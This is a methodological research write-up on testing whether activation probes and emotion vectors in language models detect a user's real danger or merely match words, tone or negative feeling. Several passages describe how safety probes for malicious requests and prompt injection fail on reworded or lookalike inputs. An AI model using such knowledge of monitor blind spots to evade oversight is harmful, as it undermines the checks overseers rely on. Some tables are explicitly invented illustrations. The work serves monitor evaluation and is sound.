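VADER, which uses little more than a list of sentiment scores for words, identifies the emotional texts almost as well as the classifier that uses context. The two sets of texts therefore still differ in sentiment after the emotion words are removed.

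Keeman replies that none of the 441 strongly positive or negative words VADER picked up names an emotion. They describe the situation, and include "wrong" (10 times) and "death" and "died" (8 times each). Keeman also points out that VADER gets the direction wrong for six of the eight emotions. For example, its median score is negative for the amazement texts and slightly positive for the rage texts. The context-based classifier does little better, naming the right emotion for 5.2% of the keyword-free texts, compared with 82.5% of a control set that contains emotion words.

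These replies show that the tools can't identify which emotion a text evokes. But a probe can separate emotional texts from neutral ones using any consistent difference in vocabulary, and VADER detected one. Leftover words such as "death" and "died" are an even bigger problem for a test of severity, because a word matcher for danger would pick them up.

All three tools were also fixed in advance, whereas researchers train a probe on the texts themselves. A word-count classifier trained on the same texts could learn that "deposits" and "spreadsheet" go with uneventful scenes, although neither word would be on a list of emotion words. Comparing the probe with this classifier would be fairer, especially if both were trained on five kinds of situation and tested on the sixth.

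The moderate set allows a graded test, but Keeman did not run it on a language model. The emotion classifier's average probability did, however, follow the expected order, with 0.44 for the peak texts, 0.29 for the moderate ones and 0.24 for the neutral ones. The moderate texts cover only three of the six kinds of situation and have no neutral twins, so a fair test would compare them only with peak texts from the same three kinds.

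### A perfect AUROC in the early layers

AIPsy-Affect grew out of a smaller collection of 96 keyword-free emotional texts and 96 neutral controls. *Whether, Not Which* (Keeman, 2026) used that smaller collection to test six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Linear probes separated emotional from neutral texts with an AUROC of 0.999 or 1.000 in every model. The probes reached these scores 9% to 38% of the way through the layers, depending on the model. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they did so at layer 3 of 32.

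Keeman argues that this refutes the idea that emotion circuits only detect keywords, and that the network performs a computation on meaning. The result does rule out reliance on words that name emotions, but the AUROC doesn't establish a computation on meaning. The probe was already perfect at layer 3, so it may not need much more than the vocabulary. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the difference between a safe and a dangerous dose grew only in later layers, though depths may not correspond across models. Keeman's lexical check matched the texts against fixed keyword lists, so it doesn't show how well a classifier trained on word counts would have done.

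Another control also supports the result. Keeman wrote 24 vivid texts without emotional content and scored them with the finished probe for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. At layer 10, their average probability of being emotional was 0.04, and the probe classified none of them as emotional. At layer 0, where he describes the probe as effectively a bag-of-words classifier, the average was 0.32. The model's processing evidently removed some false alarms that vocabulary alone would have caused.

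In AIPsy-Affect's larger vivid set, VADER scored the vivid texts as more negative than the matched neutral ones in 68% of pairings, almost the same share as for the emotional texts. This was because the vivid texts contain technical words such as "error" and "block". A probe that relied on generally negative words should therefore have flagged many vivid texts, and this probe did not. But the vivid texts leave out danger, urgency and human stakes, so a probe that had learned words such as "died" would also pass this control.

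Keywords are a weaker explanation when a probe also works on texts with a different vocabulary. Keeman trained probes to distinguish eight emotions in texts that name them, then tested the probes on the keyword-free texts. The AUROCs were 0.81 to 0.94, and 0.92 to 0.96 when the training and test sets were swapped. Emotion words can't account for the first result, because the test texts have none. Words about the situation could still help the probes, since a text about grief may mention a death whether or not it names the feeling. A study of severity could use the same design, training probes on messages that call their situation an emergency and testing them on messages that only describe one.

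### Alarming words in harmless messages

In the third control, the harmless messages contain alarming words and the serious ones contain plain words. For example, "This crossword is killing me and I'm dying to see the answers" is harmless, while "Dad's speech has been slurred since lunch and one side of his mouth droops. Should I let him nap?" describes a likely stroke. A word matcher trained on ordinary messages should score the crossword message higher, so its AUROC on this set should be below 0.5. A probe with an AUROC well above 0.5 on the same set must be using something other than alarming words.

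In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes, which are classifiers that take a model's activations as input, to separate malicious requests from ordinary ones. Across seven open models, the probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out requests from the same datasets. But simple classifiers given only counts of words, or of two- or three-word sequences, were 84% to 100% accurate, and mostly above 95%. The probes could therefore have reached high accuracy by matching words alone, though this doesn't prove that they did.

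The next experiment tested the probes directly. The team had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each malicious request with something harmless while keeping its grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A good probe should now label the request harmless. The results for Llama-3.1-8B on one dataset are typical:

| Version of the request | Correct label | Probe accuracy |
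|---|---|---|
| Original | Malicious | 99.5% |
| Harmful content replaced | Harmless | 20.6% |
| Harmful content replaced, then reworded | Harmless | 96.0% |

The probe classified almost four in five of the cleaned requests as malicious. Nearly all of these false alarms disappeared when GPT-4o reworded the requests without changing their harmless meaning, so the phrasing must have caused them. Wang and colleagues call this kind of phrasing an instructional pattern. They also found a second pattern, trigger words. The false-alarm rate was 40% to 80% on harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program).

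When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether requests were harmful, the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time on each dataset. The models therefore contained information that the probes missed, so a probe's reliance on word matching is no evidence that the model also relies on it.

The training data explain much of the failure. The malicious requests came from one collection and the ordinary ones from another, so style alone almost always predicted the label, and no harmless training request was phrased like a malicious one. The Tylenol pair resembles the cleaning experiment because one small change makes the message harmless and the rest stays the same. The score changed as it should for the Tylenol pair, but the emotion vectors had never been trained to separate two collections of messages.

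### Later work on such probes

Two studies from October 2026 address this problem. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) examined probes for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI agent reads. Predictions based only on text lengths and position in the conversation, without any activations, reached AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.98 on the standard evaluation. Standard probes also flagged 92% to 98% of harmless texts formatted like an injection.

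To address this, they added matched harmless cases to the training data. In applications included in the probes' training, this cut false alarms on the lookalikes to between 3% and 16%. With a threshold set on normal traffic, the new probe still caught a median of 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent. This suggests that the matched texts described above are as useful for training a severity probe as for testing one. However, the same data improved a filter that used only the text, so the improvement isn't evidence that the probe draws on anything beyond the text's surface features.

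David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, respond to Wang and colleagues' critique more directly. They add a short instruction after the user's message asking the model to classify the message, and apply the probe at the end of that instruction. They test each probe on datasets it was not trained on. In Llama-3.1-8B, the instruction raised the average AUROC by 3.8 points when it named the classes "malicious" and "benign", and by 3.6 points when it named them "A" and "B".

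The result with "A" and "B" only partly answers the objection about trigger words, although David and Fomin say it answers it. The neutral labels remove attack vocabulary from the added instruction, but the trigger words that Wang and colleagues found were in the users' requests, where they remain. The experiment shows that the improvement doesn't depend on naming the classes, but the probe could still be responding to alarming words. David and Fomin don't claim that it detects real harmfulness.

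David and Fomin's work suggests that varied training data help. The probes of Wang and colleagues, each trained on one malicious dataset, detected between 0% and 43% of the malicious requests in two others. When David and Fomin trained on several sources and tested on a new one, the AUROC was 0.93 for Llama and 0.96 for Qwen, even without the added instruction. Accuracy, unlike AUROC, depends on the threshold, so the two measures aren't directly comparable, but the threshold alone is unlikely to explain a difference this large.

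### Negation

Negating a sentence can reverse its meaning while adding a single word. For a test of severity, it isn't enough to compare "I took the pills" with "I did not take the pills", since a word matcher could learn that "not" goes with safety. The test should include situations that negation makes worse. Suppose a word matcher gives the words about a battery a total of B, the words about a fall a total of F, and "not" a weight of n:

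| Message | Situation | Word-matching score |
|---|---|---|
| My son has swallowed the battery | Dangerous | B |
| My son has not swallowed the battery | Safe | B + n |
| My son has not woken up since the fall | Dangerous | F + n |
| My son has woken up since the fall | Safer | F |

The two dangerous messages have the same combined score as the other two, B + F + n, so a score that adds up word weights can't rank both dangerous messages above both of the others, whatever the weights are. A classifier that also counts two-word sequences could rank them correctly by learning that "not woken" indicates danger, so phrases in the test should not appear in the training data.

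Sofroniew and colleagues ran the simpler version with emotions, comparing users who say they feel something with users who say they don't. The score for the negated version doesn't fall to near zero until the late layers. At "now", which comes after the emotion word and ends the user's statement, the two versions already differ in early layers, while at the colon after "Assistant" they differ only in later ones.

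Both versions contain the same emotion word, so the late-layer score can't depend on that word alone. But negation always lowers the emotion in this design, so a score that subtracted something for every "not" would produce the same result. The experiment also negates feelings that the user names, whereas a severity test would negate facts such as a swallowed battery.

### Identical endings

The last control changes something early in a message and takes the reading later, on words that both versions share. The anniversary message described earlier, which says things with the user's partner have been either "hard" or "good" lately, is an example.

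On the shared words, the late-layer difference in the "happy" score is largest at "throwing", near the start of the party description, and then stays small. It becomes pronounced again at the colon after "Assistant", where Sofroniew and colleagues suggest the model is preparing to congratulate one user and support the other.

The words at each point of the shared text are identical, so the score there can't depend only on the current word. It may still depend on an earlier one, because "hard" and "good" are emotional words, and attention could carry their tone forward without the model inferring what a party means for a struggling couple. The small difference after "throwing" would fit that explanation. The Tylenol pair is a better test because a digit has no emotional tone to carry forward.

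For situations without numbers, a test can also use two messages that contain the same words in a different order, with only the second describing an emergency. In the first, the pills were in the cupboard and the sweets were on the floor. In the second, the sweets were in the cupboard and the pills were on the floor. Both messages continue, "My toddler ate what was on the floor. What should I do?"

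If the first sentences are otherwise identical, the two messages have the same word counts and the same pairs of neighbouring words, so a classifier that uses only these features must give them equal scores. A higher score for the second message on the shared ending requires connecting "what was on the floor" with the pills.

Word order still predicts the danger, because the dangerous version always mentions the pills second. Half of the messages should therefore say that the toddler ate what was in the cupboard, so that the dangerous version of those messages mentions the pills first. Neither the words nor their order then predicts the danger by itself. A difference measured at the end of the prompt could still come from the model planning a warning, so the most useful place to measure is at the words about what the toddler ate.

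### Where emotion vectors peak

Another way to check for word matching is to run a vector over ordinary text and see which tokens score highest. If the "afraid" vector only detected the word "afraid", its highest scores should fall on that word. Hollowell ran this check in September 2026 with the 171 vectors from the replication on Gemma 2 27B, using 47,274 documents from public collections.

Of the vectors, 52.6% peaked on tokens with no conceptual content, namely numerals (21.1%), punctuation or symbols (13.5%), whitespace (11.7%) and function words (6.4%). The true share of misplaced peaks may be higher, since Hollowell did not judge whether the remaining peaks were relevant to the emotion. Random directions peaked on such tokens more often (66%), so part of the pattern comes from looking at extreme scores rather than from the emotion vectors.

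The 6.1% figure mentioned earlier comes from the 20 highest-scoring documents for each emotion. Only 148 of these 3,420 documents contained the emotion's own word, and the peak fell on that word in 9 of those 148. This rules out the simplest form of word matching, in which a vector responds mainly to the word for its emotion.

The peaks fall on the emotion word 6.1% of the time, which is low but well above chance. The high-scoring documents that Hollowell stored average about 1,150 tokens, so if the emotion word appears once in a document, a token picked at random has about a 0.09% chance of being that word. The peaks hit it roughly 70 times as often. Some documents may repeat the word, which would reduce this ratio, but the vectors clearly respond to it.

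The result also doesn't rule out matching on other words. The 320 top passages for sixteen fear-related vectors had only 72 different peaks, and Hollowell describes the vectors as behaving like a single detector for a racing heart. As noted earlier, the stories behind Anthropic's "afraid" vector describe similar symptoms, so wording alone could raise the score for a user who reports palpitations.

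A peak on an empty token also doesn't show that the vector has captured an abstract idea, because the location of a peak doesn't establish what raised the score. Many of the numeral peaks fall on the digit in labels such as "NAME_1", which replace people's names in one collection. In Hollowell's example, the label comes before "was overjoyed", so "overjoyed" can't have raised the score at the digit. The score may reflect earlier sentences about the person or be an accident of the label's format.

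### Lexical baselines to run beside a probe

After controls have removed particular cues, a baseline measures how much the remaining ones can explain. Three baselines are worth running, each trained and tested on the same messages as the probe.

The first counts words. If x_j is the number of times word j appears in a message, the score is

s = b + w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + …

where b and the weights come from the training labels. The counts should also cover two- and three-word sequences, since Wang and colleagues found that probes can pick up phrasing as well as vocabulary. This baseline is cheap and can be hard to beat. It labelled most of the high-stakes training data correctly, and in Tayebi Arasteh's study of clinical evidence, a similar classifier did better than the activation probes.

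The second baseline uses the model's own input embeddings, from before the first layer. For a message of T tokens with embeddings e_1 to e_T, it averages them:

ē = (e_1 + e_2 + … + e_T) / T

The researcher then trains the same kind of probe on ē. Words with related meanings tend to have similar embeddings, so this baseline can recognise "perished" after seeing only "died" in training, which a word counter can't. It still has no information about word order or context, so it would give the two messages about pills and sweets the same score.

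For an emotion vector, the corresponding baseline is a second vector computed from the embeddings of the same stories. Sofroniew and colleagues expected that a simple embeddings model might recover a similar arrangement of emotions, and Hollowell's results, described earlier, largely support this. Before any layer ran, the "afraid" and "scared" vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.960, close to their similarity at layer 31. High similarity between such vectors is therefore poor evidence that the model has processed a situation.

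Hollowell (2026), in *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, extended the comparison to six Gemma 2 models. These are the ranges of the correlations with human ratings:

| Property rated | Input embeddings | About two-thirds of the way through the model |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasantness | 0.48 to 0.51 | 0.71 to 0.78 |
| Arousal | 0.12 to 0.18 | 0.36 to 0.67 |

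Word embeddings alone carry a good part of the information about pleasantness but little about arousal, with which none of their correlations was statistically significant. The same comparison for severity would show how much the model's layers add to what the embeddings already carry. If a severity score only reflected how unpleasant a message is, the embeddings should already account for a good part of it.

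The third baseline is a probe trained on the output of a small sentence encoder, a model that turns a whole text into one list of numbers. If this probe does as well as the probe on the large model's activations, the danger is easy to detect from the text, and a monitor may not need the activations. That result wouldn't show that the large model had only matched words, because the encoder probe can also use word order and some context.

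These baselines are most informative on the control sets. The following AUROCs are invented:

| Test messages | Word counts | Input embeddings | Sentence encoder | Activation probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary messages | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Matched twins | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Alarming but harmless, plain but dangerous | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Same words in a different order | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.80 |

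On ordinary messages, the probe scores 0.98, only 0.05 above the word counts, so nearly all of its success could come from vocabulary. The third row is much stronger evidence, because the words there suggest the wrong answer and the probe still ranks most messages correctly. In the fourth row, the two lexical baselines can do no better than chance. If the probe had also dropped to 0.50 there, its high score on ordinary messages would have been weak evidence that it measures danger.

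Trained baselines have an advantage over a fixed emotion vector because they learn from severity labels. A word-count classifier could therefore reach a higher AUROC than the "afraid" vector on ordinary messages even if the vector does more than match words. A fairer comparison is a version of the vector computed from input embeddings, which also uses no severity labels. If that version separates the messages equally well, the test provides no evidence that the model's layers add anything.

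## Separating the user's danger from the user's tone and from negative feeling in general

A score can pass every test for word matching and still depend on how upset the user sounds or how unpleasant the subject is. The risk is greater with a borrowed direction such as "afraid", because fear has much in common with other emotions and people often feel it when they are safe.

### What a fear direction may be following

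The pleasantness axis described earlier accounts for 26% of the variance among Claude Sonnet 4.5's emotion vectors. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the next axis tracks arousal and accounts for another 15%. Fear is near the unpleasant end of the first axis and the high-arousal end of the second. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B rated emotion words from −1 to 1 and gave "fear" −0.70 for pleasantness and 0.80 for arousal.

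A rise in the "afraid" score could therefore come from distress in the user's tone, negative feeling of any kind, arousal or bad news, rather than from the severity of the user's situation. A user who is distraught about a haircut, resentful of a colleague, thrilled by a child's first steps or disappointed by a failed application may be in no danger. The cheerful user who took an overdose shows no distress but is in great danger.

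Comparing fear with another negative emotion doesn't automatically rule out these alternative explanations. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) planned to separate arousal from negative feeling by contrasting fear with sadness, assuming that fear involves more arousal. But in the annotations of its material, sadness had the higher mean arousal (3.75 against 3.41), so the contrast couldn't separate the two as planned. There is also no standard arousal direction to subtract. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) rebuilt emotion vectors in two open models, and how closely their second axis matched arousal depended on which model had written the stories. The correlation reached 0.45 with one set of stories and at most 0.17 with the other.

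### Crossing tone with danger

The way to separate tone from danger is to vary both, so that each level of danger appears in each tone. Two published messages already supply the difficult combinations. In one from Sofroniew and colleagues, the user plays down weeks of chest pain. In the other, a low-stakes training example from McKenzie and colleagues, the user begs friends to end a "pointless debate about where to have dinner". Two new messages complete the design:

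| | In danger | Safe |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | Sharp chest pains for a few weeks, which the user is sure are nothing | "We can't decide where to have dinner on Friday. Any ideas?" |
| Distressed | "I've had sharp chest pains for weeks and I'm terrified. Please help me!" | Friends starving and waiting "in agony" while they choose a restaurant |

These four messages still confound danger with topic, since both dangerous ones are about chest pain and both safe ones are about dinner. A better set changes only the object swallowed to vary danger and one sentence to vary tone. In each message, a parent says their toddler has just swallowed either a button battery or a raisin, then adds either "No rush, but should I do anything?" or "Please help, I can't stop shaking!"

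Records of emergency calls show that callers are often calm in dangerous situations. *Is dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation affected by a bystander’s emotional stress state* examined 655 calls about cardiac arrests, which are life-threatening. Only 211 of the callers (32%) were emotionally stressed. Relatives of the patient made up 86% of the stressed callers and 41% of the others, so tone depended partly on who was calling.

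However, tone does carry some information about danger. *Features of Emergency Medical System calls*, a systematic review, cites one study in which a calm caller could falsely reassure the dispatcher, and another in which dispatchers recognised cardiac arrest most often when callers were hysterical or uncooperative. A model could reasonably give some weight to panic when the facts are vague. Panic over a raisin, for example, might suggest that the child is choking. People who don't know the purpose of the test should therefore grade the danger in every message, and the researcher should drop any set in which the tone changed the grade.

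The four scores give two averages, one for the effect of danger and one for the effect of tone. Suppose the scores are 0.30 for calm and in danger, 0.50 for distressed and in danger, 0.05 for calm and safe, and 0.25 for distressed and safe (invented numbers). Then:

danger effect = (0.30 + 0.50) / 2 − (0.05 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.25

tone effect = (0.50 + 0.25) / 2 − (0.30 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.20

In an ordinary test set, people in danger sound upset and safe people sound calm, so the comparison is between 0.50 and 0.05. The difference of 0.45 is the danger effect plus the tone effect. Tone accounts for almost half of it, but a researcher could not tell this from such a test set. Comparing the calm user in danger with the distressed safe user gives a difference of 0.05, which is the danger effect minus the tone effect.

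In a related check, McKenzie and colleagues trained their high-stakes probe on messages in one of the four tones in their data, tested it on the others and found no significant effect on accuracy. This is encouraging, but accuracy depends only on which side of a threshold each score falls. Their synthetic messages are easy to separate, so a vulnerable tone could raise every score a little without changing any classification. In separate tests with hand-written prompts, they found that humour sometimes lowered the score of a high-stakes message, so the probe might underrate the danger to a cheerful user.

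### What each explanation predicts

The model could be responding to something other than tone or danger, and the four crossed messages can't separate all the possibilities. The table adds two messages, one about a dog that has died and one about a daughter's first steps, modelled on ones that Sofroniew and colleagues used to check their vectors.

| Message | Severity | Distress | Negative feeling | Arousal | Bad news |
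|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm, in danger | High | Low | Medium | Low | High |
| Distressed, in danger | High | High | High | High | High |
| Calm, safe | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Distressed, safe | Low | High | Medium | High | Low |
| Calm report that an old dog has died | Low | Low | Medium | Low | High |
| Overjoyed report of a child's first steps | Low | Low | Low | High | Low |

A score for bad news matches a score for severity on the first four messages. The message about the dead dog separates them, because the news is bad but nobody is in danger. Arousal and distress also predict the same scores on every message before the overjoyed parent's. "Medium" in the negative-feeling column means that either an unpleasant event or an unpleasant tone raises the score, and that both together raise it further.

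The safe messages should also include some that are hostile to the model, for reasons explained below in the discussion of work on pain. The calm messages should be as specific as the distressed ones, to control for rich detail as Keeman's vivid, emotion-free texts do.

### Reading several directions together

A single score often isn't enough to tell which row of possibilities it belongs to, but scores on several directions together often are. The clearest example is "loving", which rose before the reply in all eight of the scenarios described earlier. It was also active for all twelve messages that Sofroniew and colleagues used to check their vectors, including the one about the daughter's first steps. They attribute this to the model's tendency to reply with empathy. Someone who tested only "loving" on an overdose message would see it rise and might conclude that the model had registered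 the danger, but it would also have risen for a message about ancient honey.

The result would be more informative if "afraid" rose while "sad" and "angry" stayed level and "loving" rose no more than it does for a safe message. Grief should raise "sad" more than "afraid", and excitement should raise "happy".

A message from a user in danger has to be compared with a matched safe message, because a model has a characteristic emotional profile even when nothing is wrong. Sofroniew and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had higher scores for emotions such as "brooding" and "gloomy" after its assistant training than before, and lower scores for "playful". The changes on neutral questions correlated at 0.90 with those on emotionally charged ones. A high "gloomy" score may therefore reflect the assistant's usual manner.

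Overlap between directions also limits what a profile can show. If two directions of length 1 have a cosine of c, any movement along one raises the score on the other by c times as much. In Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, a study of 25 open models, the average cosine between fear and negative emotion is 0.68. An activation that moves 3 units along the negative-emotion direction therefore gains about 2 units on the fear score, even if nothing specific to fear has changed. The researcher can subtract that share:

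fear beyond negative emotion = fear score − c × negative-emotion score

Here the result is 2.04 − 0.68 × 3 = 0. If a dangerous message still has a higher value than a safe one after this subtraction, general unpleasantness along that direction can't explain the difference.

### Whose harm raises the score

The October 2026 version of *The Pain Axis* looks in models with 2 to 72 billion parameters for a representation of pain distinct from other negative states. Its method and results are both relevant to choosing a direction that represents a user's danger.

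Tagliabue and colleagues wrote 200 sentences in ten categories. Five categories describe pain: physical, psychological, social, moral (being forced to act against one's values) and cognitive (such as repeated failure). The other five are controls for fear, negative emotion, bad events, bodily sensation without pain, and neutral statements. They later added separate sets for arousal, sadness, everyday neutral content and injuries that don't hurt.

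They then tested the resulting directions on 420 short conversations that had played no part in building them. In some, the user insults, rejects or threatens the model. In others, the user is in physical pain, in a psychological crisis, grieving, abused or in shock. The team read the activation at the pre-response token and expressed each score in standard deviations from that model's average over all the conversations. These are the means across models:

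| Direction | Harm aimed at the model | Suffering of the user | Neutral conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain | +0.43 | −0.60 | −0.35 |
| Fear | +0.16 | +0.38 | −0.74 |
| Negative emotion | +0.23 | +0.29 | −0.79 |
| Sadness | +0.01 | +0.30 | −0.32 |

The pain direction responds to harm aimed at the model, not to the user's suffering. Harm scored higher than suffering on this direction in all 25 models, whereas suffering scored higher on the fear and negative emotion directions. The pain direction would therefore be a bad choice for detecting a user in trouble. Conversations in which the user had a migraine, a broken arm or a kidney stone had the lowest pain score of all 21 types, at −1.43, below casual chat.

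The reversal for fear and negative emotion is much weaker than the effect for pain. Both directions rise well above neutral in either case, and the gap between the cases is only about 0.2 for fear and 0.06 for negative emotion. The reversal also depends on the format, because both gaps changed sign when the team removed the chat template and gave the speaker about to reply any of nine identities, ranging from the model's own name to a talking teapot. The safer reading is that these two directions respond to unpleasant conversations regardless of who the target is.

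Threats to shut the model down scored +0.70 on fear, and anger and insults scored +0.59 in a slightly revised set of conversations. Both scores are higher than the average for suffering users. A monitor that uses the fear score at the pre-response token could therefore rank a safe but abusive user above a user who needs help.

The pain result could partly reflect content, because the harm to the model is mostly hostility while the suffering in the user is mostly grief, abuse and illness. To test this, Tagliabue and colleagues rewrote insults so that users aimed them at themselves, turning "You're an idiot" into "I'm an idiot". This cut the pain score's rise above neutral conversation by about half, although the wording had hardly changed. Directions built from static word embeddings, which ignore context, separated pain sentences from controls with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.88 but didn't reproduce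 the gap between harm to the model and suffering in the user.

The pain direction doesn't necessarily concern the model, either. When the assistant said every line and the reading came just before the user's reply, harm to the user scored +0.46, about the same as harm to the model had scored earlier. This suggests that the direction tracks harm to whoever is about to speak, much like the present-speaker directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. A severity direction needs the same test, with the danger assigned in turn to the user, a third person and the assistant.

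### How removing shared variance changes a direction

Tagliabue and colleagues took two steps to remove what pain shares with other states. First, they subtracted the average activation across all five controls from the average for the five kinds of pain. Then they cleaned the result as Anthropic cleaned its emotion vectors, but used the control sentences instead of neutral dialogues.

The choice of baseline can greatly change how similar two directions appear. Suppose an activation has three numbers, which represent something specific to pain, unpleasantness, and something specific to fear. Pain sentences average (3, 4, 0), fear sentences (0, 4, 3) and neutral ones (0, 0, 0). Subtracting the neutral average gives a pain direction of (3, 4, 0) and a fear direction of (0, 4, 3), with a cosine of 16/25, or 0.64. If we keep the same model and sentences but use the average of fear and neutral,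 (0, 2, 1.5), as the pain baseline, the pain direction becomes (3, 2, −1.5) and its cosine with the same fear direction falls to 0.18.

The measured cosines change in a similar way. Tagliabue and colleagues built one pain direction from sentences with a fixed template and another from freely worded ones, and the last two columns below use the freely worded version:

| Baseline | The two pain directions | Pain and fear | Pain and negative emotion |
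|---|---|---|---|
| Controls for pain, neutral text for the rest | 0.61 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Neutral text for every direction | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Controls for every direction | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.14 |

The last two rows cover 23 of the 25 models. The low cosine of 0.12 with fear is therefore partly a product of the method, as Tagliabue and colleagues acknowledge. It measures how similar fear is to what remains of the pain direction after the subtraction, and doesn't show that the model represents pain and fear separately.

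Anthropic's "afraid" vector has a different baseline, which includes pleasant emotions as well as unpleasant ones, so subtracting it leaves most of the unpleasantness in. A direction for a user's danger should instead be the difference between dangerous messages and a pool of controls that share everything with them except the danger. The controls for pain can't simply be copied:

| Control used for pain | Counterpart for severity |
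|---|---|
| Fear: a threat without harm | Fear without a threat, such as a phobia of moths |
| Negative emotion, mainly anger and disgust | A user furious about a parking ticket |
| Things going badly, such as taxes | Lost luggage or a failed exam |
| Bodily sensation without pain | A harmless symptom or a correct dose |
| Intense positive experience | A user overjoyed by good news |
| Sadness without injury | Low mood without any risk of self-harm |

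The first row is the most important. A severity score must detect threats that have not yet caused harm, so subtracting sentences that describe them would remove part of the signal. Injuries that don't hurt should score below felt pain on a pain direction, and they did in every model, but on a severity direction a dangerous injury should score equally high whether or not it hurts.

### Convergent and discriminant validity

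Psychologists have long had the same problem with questionnaires, since a scale for anxiety may largely measure depression. In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed two kinds of evidence. Convergent validity means that different ways of measuring the same property agree. Discriminant validity means that a measure doesn't also track a property it shouldn't. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) applied both ideas to probes.

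Klein shows with a short argument that a high AUROC can't establish discriminant validity. Let T be 1 for a dangerous message and 0 for a safe one, and let N be 1 for a distressed user and 0 for a calm one. Compare two scores:

s₁ = T

s₂ = T + 0.5 N

Under s₂, dangerous messages score 1 or 1.5 and safe ones score 0 or 0.5. Every dangerous message scores higher than every safe one, so both scores have an AUROC of 1.0. However, only s₂ changes when a user becomes upset but the danger stays the same.

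Klein measures this dependence by editing a text so that only the unwanted property changes, then dividing the average change in score by the gap between the two classes of interest. The result is 0.5 for s₂ and 0.20 / 0.25, or 0.8, for the invented scores in the crossed design. In that design, a change of tone moves the score 80% as far as a change from safety to danger.

Real probes can be nearly as bad. Klein trained probes on two open models to read the quality of service from restaurant reviews, using data in which opinions of the service and the food agreed 90% of the time. For the Qwen2.5-7B probes statistically tied for the best AUROC, rewriting only the remarks about food moved the service score by 54% to 83% of the gap between good and bad service. Convergent evidence didn't expose the problem, because every probe with a near-best AUROC responded fully when the remarks about service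 changed, however sensitive it was to remarks about food.

Most of the systematic shift came from the training data and disappeared when the two properties were uncorrelated there, although individual reviews about food still changed the service score. A trained severity probe therefore needs equal numbers of calm and distressed messages at each level of danger.

Klein also found an easy way to choose among equally accurate probes, which is to compare their AUROC on only the cases where the two properties disagree. In this test, those cases are calm users in danger and distressed users who are safe. Choosing this way reduced the unwanted sensitivity in the three settings where it had been a problem, and lowered ordinary AUROC by at most 0.012 on average. But a score that simply fell as distress rose would also separate these cases perfectly, so the test still needs distressed users in danger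 and calm users who are safe.

Convergent evidence for a severity probe would be agreement with clinicians' grades, a rise across dose series, and similar results from a direction built on other kinds of danger. Under Campbell and Fiske's comparison, the danger probe should also correlate more with clinicians' danger grades than with a distress probe on the same activations. A probe that correlated at 0.60 with the grades and 0.70 with the distress probe would fail. The pain directions pass a similar comparison because, under all three baselines, the two versions resemble each other more than the freely worded one resembles the directions for fear or negative emotion.

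The labels must also separate danger from distress. For *CG-Probes*, Řeháček, Dušek and colleagues (2026) worked with oncologists to grade Czech patients' search queries separately for medical urgency, psychological urgency and the sensitivity of the topic. Dramatic wording alone does not raise any grade, and a calmly worded "I no longer want to live" gets the highest psychological grade. Their probes use the output of text-embedding models, not the activations of a chat model.

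The topic-sensitivity probe illustrates the problem of bad news. A query's topic explained 81% of the variance in this probe's scores, compared with 12% for the medical urgency probe and 22% for the psychological urgency probe. Řeháček and colleagues conclude that the topic-sensitivity probe had mostly learned to tell clinical queries from administrative ones. They had matched the training queries by topic for the two urgency probes but not for this one.

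The two urgency probes are more promising, but their directions still have a cosine of 0.40 to 0.60. Some overlap is expected because the psychological scale runs from distress to suicidal intent. Changing a query's medical urgency moved the medical score 3.7 times as much as a paraphrase did, but a paraphrase tests sensitivity to wording, not to distress. A direct test would add panic to a query without changing its symptoms and check that the medical score stays the same.

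## Baselines, data splits and statistics

Well-matched messages don't help much if the researcher trains or tests the probe badly. A trained probe's high score may reflect what the probe learned from its labels rather than anything the language model computed. A direction not trained on severity avoids only part of this problem.

### What a probe can learn for itself

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can achieve by memorising. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech, out of 45 tags, from the activations of an earlier language model called ELMo. They then gave the probes a control task, in which every word in the vocabulary gets a random tag and keeps it wherever it appears. "Dog" might count as a verb throughout. Such tags have no basis in language, so a probe can only get them right by remembering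 which word has which tag. The measure is

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The neural network probe is only 0.1 points better than the linear probe on the real tags but more than 20 points better at memorising random ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's 97.2%. Cutting the network's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced its accuracy. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

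To build a control task for severity, a researcher could randomly label each drug or household object "dangerous" or "harmless", regardless of dose, then train a probe on these labels and test it on new messages about the same items. If this control probe did nearly as well as the severity probe, the severity probe might also be recognising items and remembering their labels.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the distinction behind selectivity. In their view, probing estimates the mutual information between an activation R and a property T:

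I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

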